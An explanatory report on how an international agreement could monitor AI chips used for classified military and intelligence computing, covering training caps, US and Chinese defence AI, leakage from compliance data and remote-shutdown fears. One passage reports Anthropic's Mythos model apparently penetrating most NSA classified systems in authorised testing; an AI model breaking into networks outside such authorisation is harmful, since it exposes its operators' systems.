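# Military and intelligence AI computing under an agreement that monitors AI chips

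## How chip monitoring works and what classified computing is

Chip monitoring is a proposed way for governments to check that other governments keep to limits on advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The largest AI systems need thousands of specialised processors. A state that knows how many of these processors a rival owns, where they are and roughly what work they do can judge whether the rival is building a system it promised not to. Monitoring is difficult when armed forces and intelligence agencies use the same processors for secret work.

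Suppose two states agree not to train any AI model with more than a fixed amount of computation. Each gives the other a list of its data centres and lets inspectors visit them. One state also has a data centre inside an intelligence agency's compound, with the same chips as its commercial sites. The agency says it uses them to translate intercepted phone calls, which may well be true. But the chips can be switched to training a forbidden model, and nobody outside the compound can be sure how they are being used. Letting inspectors in might reveal whose calls the agency intercepts, but without inspections the other state has only a promise about what happens there.

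Researchers call the state that has to show its compliance the prover, and the state or body that checks that compliance the verifier. Under a mutual cap, each state is both. The declarations, measurements and inspections they use to check each other make up the verification regime.

### Why chips

Building an AI model takes data, algorithms and computing power. Data and algorithms fit on a disk and are easy to copy. Electricity is harder to hide, but it has many other uses. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, therefore bases its whole scheme on accounting for AI chips, which are processors specialised for AI.

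Governments can also withhold chips, which the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists among its reasons for choosing them. The United States already does this through export licences. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the H200, a second-tier chip from the American designer Nvidia, was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

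Very few firms can make these chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces about 90% of the most advanced ones, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that only the Dutch firm ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory that sits beside the processor. A verifier with people in a handful of factories could therefore count nearly every new chip. The count would be less complete if a large state built its own supply chain. Bessent said China was trying to do that and was probably many years behind.

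Large numbers of chips are hard to hide because they use a lot of power and give off a lot of heat. Analysts usually count chips in H100-equivalents, where one unit equals one Nvidia H100, a chip released in 2022. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts around the clock, roughly as much as 8,000 American homes, and has to get rid of the heat.

### The parts of a regime

The published proposals are broadly similar. A chip registry records each chip's owner and location, ideally from the day it leaves the factory. Owners declare their large sites and what they use them for. The verifier checks the declared uses and searches for undeclared sites.

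Baker and colleagues describe several ways to check how chips are used, including security features inside the chip that log its activity, devices clipped to the network cables between chips, and sensors that measure power draw. The verifier can also rerun a sample of the declared work on trusted machines and see whether the results match. Whistleblowers, staff interviews and espionage can provide further evidence.

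If every declared use of large-scale computing obeys the rule, and there are no undeclared uses, then the state obeys the rule. A state that wants to cheat needs only one gap and will target the check least likely to catch it, so Baker and colleagues rate a regime as about as strong as its weakest part. The agency's compound is such a gap even if the registry lists every chip in it, because the verifier would know where the chips are but could not confirm that the state had accounted for their use.

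Searches for undeclared data centres work well for large sites and badly for small ones. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents may cover only 2,000 square metres, but it needs an array of cooling towers, which is unusual enough on such a small building to stand out in satellite pictures. One with 1,000 can use the kind of chillers found on hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 fit in a 12-metre container. An image classifier they cite found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that.

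Paper trails help locate AI chips, but only up to a point. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them, but it has identified the buildings for only 15%. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that further tracing would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for. They conclude that a state that tried hard to conceal a site might hide one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though 100,000 would be hard. They used only public evidence, so intelligence agencies may do better.

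Much of the checking equipment does not exist yet in a form that rival states would trust. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judge in the Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. The experts behind the UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief disagreed widely about checks built into hardware. The optimists thought two years and tens of millions of dollars would bring such checks to production at scale, while the pessimists thought them impossible.

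### What a training cap measures

An AI model is a long list of numbers, called weights, together with a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them repeatedly, using huge amounts of data, until the outputs are good. Training a leading model can occupy thousands of chips for months. Fine-tuning adjusts a finished model further with a smaller set of data, for example to teach it a specialist vocabulary. Inference is running the model to produce an answer from an input such as a question or a photograph.

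The usual measure of a training run's size is the total number of FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single sum on decimal numbers, such as one multiplication. The total follows from three quantities:

total FLOP = number of chips × effective speed per chip × time

If each H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, 1,000 of them perform 4 × 10^17 per second and reach 10^24 FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took roughly four times that much computation.

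An H100's peak speed is close to 10^15 FLOP per second in the 16-bit number format common in training. The example assumes 40% of that, which is reasonable because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. A well-engineered run is faster, as is one that uses less precise 8-bit numbers. At twice the effective speed, the 29 days would shrink to about two weeks, so a cautious verifier would assume the prover can run faster than 40% of peak.

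The same formula limits how much computing a site can do. At the assumed speed, 1,000 H100s cannot do more than about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP in a year. Counting the chips can therefore rule out the largest violations without any knowledge of the work, but it helps much less when the cap is low. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty, would forbid training above 10^24 FLOP. A 1,000-chip site could pass that cap in a month, and sites of that size, which draw about one megawatt, are hard to find by satellite. Under the 10^27 cap that two other proposals would set, the same site would need about 79 years to reach the limit.

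Splitting the chips among several buildings doesn't change the product if the training method can tolerate slow links between the buildings. Harack and colleagues conservatively assume that training methods will soon be able to do this.

A cap of this kind limits the size of a training run but not what the finished model does. It treats a model that summarises medical records the same as one of identical size that picks targets for artillery. An army could also take a model trained before the agreement, fine-tune it on drone footage with a tiny fraction of the permitted computing, and run it for years, because inference doesn't count towards the training total. Baker and colleagues list limits on military models among the rules that states might verify, but they note that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow applications, and their methods cover only computing on thousands of chips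 for months. Harack and colleagues rate the prospects of verifying AI inside weapons as limited even after five years of work.

So the agency that translates phone calls is probably not breaking any rule, because its work is inference, perhaps with some fine-tuning. But it would have difficulty proving to a suspicious foreign government that it does nothing else. Monitoring under the draft treaty would begin by checking whether chips are training new models or running existing ones. The two uses have become harder to tell apart, because developers now have models generate large amounts of text to train on, and that stage of training looks like inference.

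### What makes computing classified

Governments classify information by the harm that disclosing it would do. The United States has three levels: Confidential for information whose release could cause damage to national security, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. China's law on state secrets also sets three levels. People need a clearance at the right level to see classified information, but that is often not enough. The most sensitive material is divided into compartments, each with its own list of people who need to know it, so an officer with a Top Secret clearance may not know what the team in the next room is working on.

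Computers follow the same scheme, with Secret material kept on one approved network and Top Secret material on another. US military and intelligence agencies use SIPRNet for Secret and JWICS for Top Secret. These networks are air-gapped, meaning they have no connection to the public internet. Staff move files across the gap on vetted disks or through devices that pass data in only one direction. The separation is strong but not perfect. The Stuxnet malware, which wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, reached computers with no internet connection, most likely on USB sticks.

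Classified computing depends on secure rooms as much as on secure networks. U.S. agencies handle their most sensitive material in sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs), which have guards, access logs, and walls that keep in sound and, where the threat warrants it, radio signals. People leave their phones outside. A disk that has held Top Secret data normally stays inside until it is destroyed.

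A classified data centre can use the same Nvidia chips as a commercial one, though governments publish little about how many they have. The difference for a verifier is access. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten methods, including inspections and chips that automatically send a notification when someone uses them for an unauthorised purpose. On an air-gapped network, that notification cannot get out unless the owner provides a route. Inspections would require letting foreigners into rooms that most of the host's own officials may not enter.

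### Where things stand in late 2026

No agreement of this kind is in force. Any such agreement would need the United States and China, which have talked about AI several times in recent months without coming near one. In September 2026 presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. When they met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved, but he mentioned no inspections or chip counts to go with that rule.

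On 2 December, Fauchet (2026) was still asking in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises* whether companies, governments or an independent body would monitor compliance. A week earlier, a group of Chinese and Western researchers had published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), on how the US and China might verify AI commitments. It describes methods of varying maturity and says that practical arrangements need more research and testing. If negotiators get as far as drafting an agreement, they will have to decide what happens to the data centre in the compound, and there are three broad possibilities.

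The parties to the agreement could monitor classified chips in the same way as all the others and rely on technical safeguards to keep the content of the work hidden.

The agreement could exempt certain chips or facilities from monitoring altogether. The chips covered by such an exemption form the exempt pool.

Or they could check defence computing through a separate channel, with different rules, different inspectors or fewer parties than civilian checks have.

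## Where military and intelligence AI runs today

Governments publish little about their classified AI chips, so a negotiator would have to estimate the American and Chinese totals from budget documents, company announcements, court rulings, purchase notices and anonymous officials quoted in the press. These sources show fairly clearly who supplies the American agencies, but not how much computing those agencies have, and they show much less about China.

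### Amazon's classified regions

American agencies run their classified AI models mainly on Amazon's cloud, according to a May 2026 New York Times article reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, rents out computing from groups of data centres called regions, some of which it reserves for government work. Amazon says its first Top Secret region dates from 2014 and its first Secret region from 2017. It had added a second of each by 2025.

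SiliconANGLE (2025) reported on 24 November that Amazon planned to invest up to $50 billion in AI and supercomputing for the US government. Construction was to start in 2026 and add nearly 1.3 gigawatts across the Top Secret regions, the Secret regions and GovCloud, which handles sensitive but unclassified work. If 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts, 1.3 gigawatts could power about 1.3 million of them. This estimate is rough because newer chips do more computing per watt and some of the power will go to ordinary supercomputing.

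"Up to $50 billion" is Amazon's own maximum, and the company did not say how it would split the capacity between classified and unclassified regions. If only a tenth went to classified regions, they would still gain room for about 130,000 H100s.

Some classified work has never moved to the cloud. On 30 June 2026 AWS offered intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in credits to cover the cost of moving. PYMNTS's *AWS Spending Billions on Public Cloud and AI Efforts* (2026) reports that many workloads had yet to move and that the cost had kept some on the agencies' own systems. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, has a data centre in Utah that reportedly draws up to 65 megawatts. The number of AI chips there is secret.

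Defence contractors also have classified computers. Until this summer they had to build and maintain their own, according to Washington Technology's *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads* (2026). AWS now rents them cloud capacity for work up to the Secret level and says this cuts set-up time from months to days. A declaration that covered only government sites would therefore miss some classified computing.

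Amazon also has a new competitor in CoreWeave, which rents AI chips to the biggest AI developers. On 30 July 2026, CoreWeave said it would install its platform in SCIF-accredited data centres for American intelligence and defence agencies. Its partner Leidos, a defence contractor, will handle the security accreditation and the links to the agencies' missions (Constantin, 2026, *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*). The announcement describes future work, so it does not yet add to an estimate of the chips in use.

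### The $9 billion request

In May 2026, unnamed current and former officials told the New York Times that the White House had approved a secret $9 billion request to buy advanced chips for the spy agencies. The White House would not discuss the request, and its spokesman called the leaked claims selectively sourced and unverified. The $9 billion is about a ninth of the $81.9 billion the administration requested for the whole National Intelligence Program in fiscal year 2027, a total published in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026).

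The agencies needed the $9 billion because they had not budgeted for the newest hardware. The CIA, the NSA and others on classified networks could not test or use the latest versions of ChatGPT, which need Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. Those chips require liquid cooling and far more electricity than older data centres supply, so part of the money would pay for buildings that can house them. Officials told the Times that companies cannot quickly convert a commercial data centre to classified use, so new capacity would arrive well after the funding.

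The administration was also reprogramming $800 million (shifting it from other purposes) to get some computing sooner. That figure comes from the same anonymous officials.

The $9 billion needed approval from Congress, and the published budget documents do not show whether Congress has given it. On 24 June the administration asked for $67.1 billion in extra defence money for fiscal year 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Supplemental Budget Request* (2026) lists $12.1 billion of this as "Other Classified Programs" and $5.1 billion as "Cybersecurity and Autonomy". The chip money might be in the classified item, but the public breakdown doesn't identify it. House appropriators held a closed hearing on the request on 1 July, and several reportedly wanted more detail.

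Congress could also provide the money through the regular budget for fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October, but that budget is late. As of September, Congress had not passed the annual defence authorisation act (Congressional Research Service, 2026). In mid-November, the Senate's main defence spending bill was still a committee draft (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense*, 2026). The bill would provide nearly $1.1 trillion for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies (committee summary, *Defense, 2027*), so $9 billion for chips would be less than 1% of it.

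Foreign negotiators may never see the $9 billion item, because the Senate Intelligence Committee puts the amounts it authorises in a classified schedule that is closed to the public and that senators may read under special rules. For now, the $9 billion is best treated as a sum the White House wanted in May 2026, not as a measure of chips in place.

### Computers the government owns

The Department of Energy's nuclear weapons laboratories run classified work on their own supercomputers. One of them, Venado at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, has about 2,560 Nvidia chips roughly as fast as H100s. Los Alamos researchers have run OpenAI's o3 model on Venado for national security research. The laboratory announced this in August 2025, and OpenAI's chief global affairs officer mentioned it in a letter to congressional leaders on 26 May 2026 (Lehane 2026).

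Lehane called Venado the exception and said the government had underinvested in such machines. OpenAI has an interest in saying so, because a government with more chips could run more of its models. But the officials who spoke to the New York Times also described a shortage, and some of them worked for the affected agencies.

El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, is much larger than Venado. It is mainly used to simulate nuclear weapons, but its more than 43,000 AMD processors can also train AI models. If each processor ran at the effective speed assumed earlier for an H100, and the machines did nothing else, Venado could perform 10^24 FLOP in about 11 days and El Capitan in less than a day. Under a cap that low, verifiers would need to monitor supercomputers bought for physics as closely as those bought for AI.

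### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

The Pentagon changed its main AI supplier this year. Its classified systems had relied on Claude models from the American company Anthropic. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, has said that depending on a single model was a mistake regardless of the dispute that followed.

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company's terms barred the use of Claude in weapons that kill without human control and in the mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February, he gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept such a term, and the company refused.

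On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk. Three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The dates come from the appeals court's opinion, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

The Pentagon says it must be free to use defence software for every lawful purpose. Anthropic says the government punished it for opposing the two uses it had ruled out, violating its right to free speech and misusing a security law.

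Courts have split over the Pentagon's two designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, made under separate laws. In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, found one unlawful, writing that the government had wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic and had no real basis for thinking the company would sabotage its model. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. The dissenting judge thought that a supplier openly enforcing its own restrictions was not the kind of risk the law covers, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

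Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Constantin, October 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The court had not decided by 20 November (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

The Pentagon kept removing Claude in the meantime, and the 180 days ran out on 2 September. About a week later, Michael told reporters that roughly 90% of the classified work had moved to other companies' models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The 90% was a spoken estimate from a senior official on one side of a lawsuit, and he did not explain how the Pentagon had measured it.

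### Which models agencies use now

The most prominent military system affected by the change was the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. Commanders use it to combine intelligence and follow the battlefield, and language models inside it help staff choose targets. Michael said Maven's users now had OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. The Pentagon hasn't explained exactly how it used AI to find targets in Iran.

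The number of companies allowed on classified networks will probably grow. In May the Pentagon said it had reached deals that would add several of the largest technology companies, all of which accepted "any lawful use" terms.

Some military AI runs outside classified networks. GenAI.mil is a chatbot portal that the Pentagon plans to open to more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. It started with Google's Gemini in December 2025 and added ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026. Its security rating, Impact Level 5, covers sensitive but unclassified data (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). Staff use the new version of ChatGPT for planning, logistics and administration, including travel forms. An agreement that exempted all "military AI" would exempt this office work as well as targeting.

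In April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, was using Anthropic's Mythos model despite the Pentagon's designation. Mythos is known for finding and exploiting software flaws. White House chief of staff Susie Wiles authorised the agency to continue, partly because Mythos could run on the older chips that the agency already had.

By late May the government and Anthropic were finalising a classified contract without the "any lawful use" clause. The contract would bar the NSA from using the model on Americans' data. Officials said the spy agencies accepted this limit because the law already restricts their collection of data on Americans. OpenAI's Pentagon contract did not cover the NSA then, so the agency would have needed a separate deal to use ChatGPT.

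In June the administration restricted exports of Anthropic's most advanced models, and parts of the NSA lost access to the newest version, Mythos 5. The agency might still have had access to earlier versions, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026), which relied on two anonymous sources. No good public account describes what the NSA has used since.

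The same article describes one classified use. Senator Mark Warner said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. A US official later told The Economist's defence editor that Warner had misunderstood, and that authorised testers had been using the model to look for weaknesses in internal networks.

A list of suppliers can go out of date quickly. This year the Pentagon replaced most of its classified AI in about six months, and the NSA gained and lost access to a model within weeks. In June President Trump signed a memo telling national security agencies to adopt AI faster and work more closely with AI companies (DiMolfetta 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*).

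### The Super Intelligence Office

In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, which oversees Maven, became the Super Intelligence Office. Its head said that existing programmes and partnerships would continue "uninterrupted", and the office runs today's commercial models. The new name could confuse people drafting a treaty, because researchers use "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems far more capable than humans, as does the draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues.

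The Defense Department's frontier AI organization has also become harder for outsiders to follow. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the organization's redesigned website names only two officials, and that Pentagon spokespeople declined in November to say who ran Maven. Former officials told Vincent that soldiers, companies and Congress needed to know who was accountable.

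### China

The best public evidence on AI in the People's Liberation Army (PLA) comes from its purchase notices. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) studied about 66,000 procurement records from April to November 2020 and found 343 contracts for AI-related equipment. It estimated from these that the PLA spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI-related systems. The estimate predates ChatGPT and extrapolates from contracts the PLA chose to publish.

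CSET identified 97 AI chips in the same records, nearly all designed by American companies, mainly Nvidia, Xilinx, Intel and Microsemi. It found no orders for high-end Chinese chips. In January 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese military bodies, state research institutes and universities had kept buying small batches of Nvidia chips after the United States banned their export, mostly from little-known Chinese suppliers. The quantities were far too small to train a leading model. The purchases show that the PLA was willing to buy restricted chips, but they are weak evidence of how many it had.

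The PLA may be moving to domestic hardware. An analyst at the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, told Reuters in 2025 that more PLA contractors were claiming to use only Chinese chips, such as Huawei's. Reuters could not confirm that they did. A switch would make it harder for other governments to estimate the Chinese total, because records from Nvidia and its suppliers would no longer help.

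The public record on models is a little better. In 2024 researchers linked to the PLA's Academy of Military Science described ChatBIT, a military question-answering tool. They built it with a tiny training job, fine-tuning Llama, a model that the American company Meta lets anyone download, on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. Meta said that Llama's licence forbade military use.

In October 2025 Reuters found about a dozen PLA tenders from that year that mentioned models from DeepSeek, a private Chinese company, and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. A tender shows what a military unit wants to buy but does not prove that anyone delivered it.

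Civilian firms supply much of the rest. China's policy of military-civil fusion encourages the armed forces to use commercial technology. CSET examined nearly 2,900 AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024 and found more than 1,500 winners. State-owned defence companies were prominent among them, as were universities and young private firms with little history of military work.

The notices do not show where the PLA runs its models. DeepSeek and Qwen publish their models' weights, so a military unit can download a model and run it on its own machines without the developer's help or knowledge. It seems likely that the PLA does much of its secret work this way, but nobody has published as much about its data centres as Amazon has about its classified regions.

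### Other states

Israel's armed forces have used both their own systems and American clouds. Ynetnews' *Not tanks or jets* describes a strategy of in-house development, in which military software planned recent strikes without relying entirely on outside clouds. In August 2025 the Guardian reported that an Israeli intelligence unit had stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. A month later Microsoft said that it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. Ynetnews overstates this decision when it writes that the armed forces were removed from Azure.

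Australia, like the United States, has chosen to have a commercial company build its classified cloud. In July 2024 its government said it would pay AWS at least A$2 billion over the following decade to build a Top Secret cloud in Australia. An agreement that counted chips by the nationality of their operator would treat this cloud's chips as American, although an Australian agency decides what runs on them.

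### Who owns the machines and what they do

Most classified US work with large language models runs on machines that companies operate in facilities closed to their other customers, so cloud providers already know how many chips many secret programmes use. Government-owned machines run the weapons laboratories' simulations, some AI research and the older agency work that has not moved to company-run machines. In China, most military and intelligence AI work probably runs on machines that the military owns, but the evidence is thin.

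No government has published how its classified computing divides between training and inference. Public information about the United States suggests that its classified computing is mostly inference. AI companies train models such as ChatGPT in their own commercial data centres and then deliver the trained models. The uses that officials describe, such as searching intercepts for overlooked messages, helping to pick targets and testing networks for weaknesses, all consist of running a model.

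The chip shortage also suggests that agencies are not training their own frontier models. In the spring of 2026 they lacked the chips to run the newest ChatGPT on their classified networks, and training a comparable model from scratch takes far more computing than running one for a few thousand analysts.

Military and intelligence agencies surely do some fine-tuning, and perhaps train some smaller specialised models. Amazon's government regions offer tools for training, customising and running models, and PLA researchers did a small version of this work with ChatBIT. Congress is still asking how the spy agencies use AI. The Senate's intelligence bill would require the Director of National Intelligence to review AI's role in choosing people and places to attack, and to report new uses of AI before agencies deploy them.

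The proportions could also change quickly. Grace Blackwell chips train models as well as they run them, and once the planned data centres open, a shortage of computing will no longer be a reason to doubt that the agencies are training large models.

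## What monitoring would reveal and why defence agencies object

An agency that only runs trained models could comply with a cap on training without changing anything it does. It would probably still object to monitoring, because the checks could reveal information to a rival, the monitoring equipment might have hidden functions, and a system able to shut down chips might shut them down during a war.

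### What a compliance report gives away

Suppose an intelligence agency's data centre has 10,000 H100-equivalents, which can supply at most 1.68 million chip-hours a week, and the agency agrees to tell a rival only how many chip-hours it uses each week. For months it reports about 900,000. Then it reports 1.5 million for three weeks in a row, and soon afterwards its government launches an air campaign. The next time the figure jumps, the rival has a warning, though it has never seen any of the agency's data.

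In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Mark Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, points out that someone checking the size of a training run could also learn how fast a state can mobilise its chips, where its bottlenecks are and which facilities do national-security work. Patterns of outages could show how reliable the country's computing is. A rival can learn more by combining this information with satellite pictures, hiring records and supply-chain records. It can also store the reports and analyse them again years later with better AI, so the agency has to allow for tools that don't exist yet.

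Some of the information is already public, including Amazon's planned capacity and the location of most very large data centres. Confirming the address of a large site would therefore do an American agency little harm. Revealing a one-megawatt site that no satellite has identified would do more. Disclosure would also harm China more, because little is known about where the PLA runs its models.

A site's pattern of activity is harder to learn from outside, and how much of it a monitoring regime would expose depends on the cap. At the speed assumed earlier, 10,000 H100s reach 10^24 FLOP in about three days. If the cap were that low, a verifier would need data every day or two to detect a violation before it was complete, and that data would show when the agency was busy. The same chips would need about eight years to reach a cap of 10^27 FLOP. A yearly chip count would then be nearly enough,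 provided the state had not linked those chips to others elsewhere, and it would not reveal surges in activity.

An agency could also hide a surge by keeping its chips busy all the time, as armies once sent dummy radio messages to mask a rise in real ones. This wastes electricity and hides less if the verifier has sensors on the power supply and network cables as well as a weekly total of chip use.

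### Back doors and off switches

Agencies also have reason to distrust the monitoring equipment. A device inside a secret building might record more than the agreement allows, or let a foreign government turn the chips off. Both fears came up in 2025 over a commercial product.

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain security risks in the H20, a chip the company sold to Chinese customers. The regulator noted that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to carry tracking functions, and said that American AI experts had disclosed tracking and remote-shutdown technologies in Nvidia's chips (Xinhua, *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks*, 2025). Nvidia denied having any such back door, and its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that its processors "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" (Sun,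 2025).

The regulator's statement relied on what Americans had said and did not identify a back door in any particular chip. China also had a commercial motive for steering buyers towards domestic chips. The alarm did not end Chinese purchases. In 2026 Nvidia confirmed a Chinese order for the more powerful H200 after months of uncertainty from Beijing, according to Tom's Hardware.

But the fear had some basis in American plans. In 2025 Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who used to design chips, told Reuters about a planned bill to track exported chips and stop unlicensed ones from booting up. He said Nvidia had already built much of the tracking technology into its chips, and independent experts agreed.

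Foster later cosponsored the Chip Security Act, which was introduced in May 2025 and focuses on chips' location. One method it allows is for a server at a known place to contact the chip and time the answer. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means that the chip is no more than about 1,000 kilometres away. A chip on an air-gapped network could not answer. The bill also allows audits at the buyer's site, or attestations from an American-headquartered company that controls the chips.

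Nvidia's trade association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Foster has since told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's own representatives privately called the requirements feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

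In June 2026 the bill's sponsor, Bill Huizenga, offered a version for the House defence bill that would apply to no chip inside the United States (Huizenga, 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). Under the same text, the bill could not be read as requiring kill switches or anything else that would meaningfully weaken a chip's cybersecurity. Its drafters evidently saw the danger that worried the Chinese regulator, and they wanted tracking only for chips that go abroad. By mid-November Congress was still negotiating the bill as part of the annual defence act, with a final text expected in December (Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*).

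None of this shows directly how the NSA or the PLA would respond to a treaty device. But a government that objects to a foreign tracking feature in commercial data centres is unlikely to accept one in a military compound. American lawmakers have not offered to have their own country's chips tracked either.

Checks that ran on security features inside Nvidia chips would expose China more than the United States, because China would have to trust an American designer while American agencies would be trusting a domestic supplier. If the PLA moves to Huawei chips, American verifiers would instead have to trust a Chinese chip's reports about itself. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems with on-chip checks. As an alternative, they propose a separate device, such as a power meter, that both sides have vetted.

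Vetting a monitoring device can show whether it could shut down chips more easily than whether it could leak secrets. If engineers from both sides can take a power meter apart and see that it has no means of cutting the current, it cannot stop the chips. But taking it apart doesn't settle whether its readings leak secrets, because that depends on what someone can infer from them.

### Chips that might stop in a war

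Under Foster's original idea, chips would refuse to boot without a licence, so a defence ministry would worry about losing the use of them. Suppose a treaty required every chip to receive a new licence each month from a body that both states control. The chips would stop within a month if the rival withheld its consent during a war, if the link to the licensing body broke, or if an attack disabled that body. The Pentagon dropped Claude over restrictions set by an American company, and it is unlikely to be more willing to accept a mechanism that Beijing could use to shut down its chips.

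This objection is very strong against licensing but weak against measurement, because chips keep working when a meter fails and the verifier only loses data for a while. That still worries verifiers, since a state that wanted to cheat could break the meter and claim the failure was accidental. A regime can be designed so that chips stop when monitoring fails, which suits the verifier, or so that they keep running, which suits the armed forces. Only the second design seems to have a chance of acceptance for classified chips. It could treat a long or repeated monitoring failure as a violation without disabling the chips.

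Baker and colleagues urge caution about verification tools that also serve as enforcement tools, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. That would protect a state from one hostile government acting alone, but would not help much if most of the parties were its enemies.

### When no level of transparency will do

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) offers a general explanation of why objections like these prevent agreements. Arms races are expensive for both sides, and inspectors with enough access could detect almost any cheating, yet states seldom agree to limit arms. The paper argues that this is because inspectors would also see things other than cheating.

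In their model, one state (the prover) may secretly arm while another (the verifier) watches. A deal has to meet two requirements. The transparency requirement is that the prover's arming must be visible enough that cheating isn't worthwhile. The security requirement is that the verifier must not learn so much that it would do better to break the deal and use the knowledge to attack, back a coup or build up its own forces. The verifier can promise not to exploit what it sees, but it cannot make the promise binding.

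An example with invented numbers shows how the requirements conflict. Suppose the prover gains 30 from secretly training a forbidden model and loses 50 if caught. Cheating has no expected benefit once the chance of detection reaches 60%, because 60% of 50 is 30. If the verifier's satellites and spies provide 30%, the prover has to give the verifier enough access to supply the rest.

The verifier gets 40 from keeping the deal and, with no inspections, would get 20 from breaking it. With each extra ten points of detection, the verifier learns something useful in a conflict. That knowledge might add 4 to the value of breaking the deal at a commercial site with few secrets nearby, and 10 at an intelligence compound.

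| Chance of detecting cheating | Prover's expected loss if it cheats (gain: 30) | Verifier's gain from breaking the deal, commercial site | Verifier's gain from breaking the deal, intelligence compound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15 | 20 | 20 |
| 50% | 25 | 28 | 40 |
| 60% | 30 | 32 | 50 |
| 80% | 40 | 40 | 70 |

At the commercial site, any detection rate from 60% to 80% satisfies both sides. At the compound, the verifier would be tempted to break the deal at any rate above 50%, but the prover would cheat at any rate below 60%, so no agreement can cover it. In this example, the compound is near things worth knowing about, but it isn't hiding a violation.

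Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspections leak nothing, some level of monitoring always supports a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat, because the inspected state loses nothing by opening up. If that holds for chips, reducing leakage could help an agreement as much as improving detection. They also show that their main results hold when both states can arm, as both could under a mutual cap.

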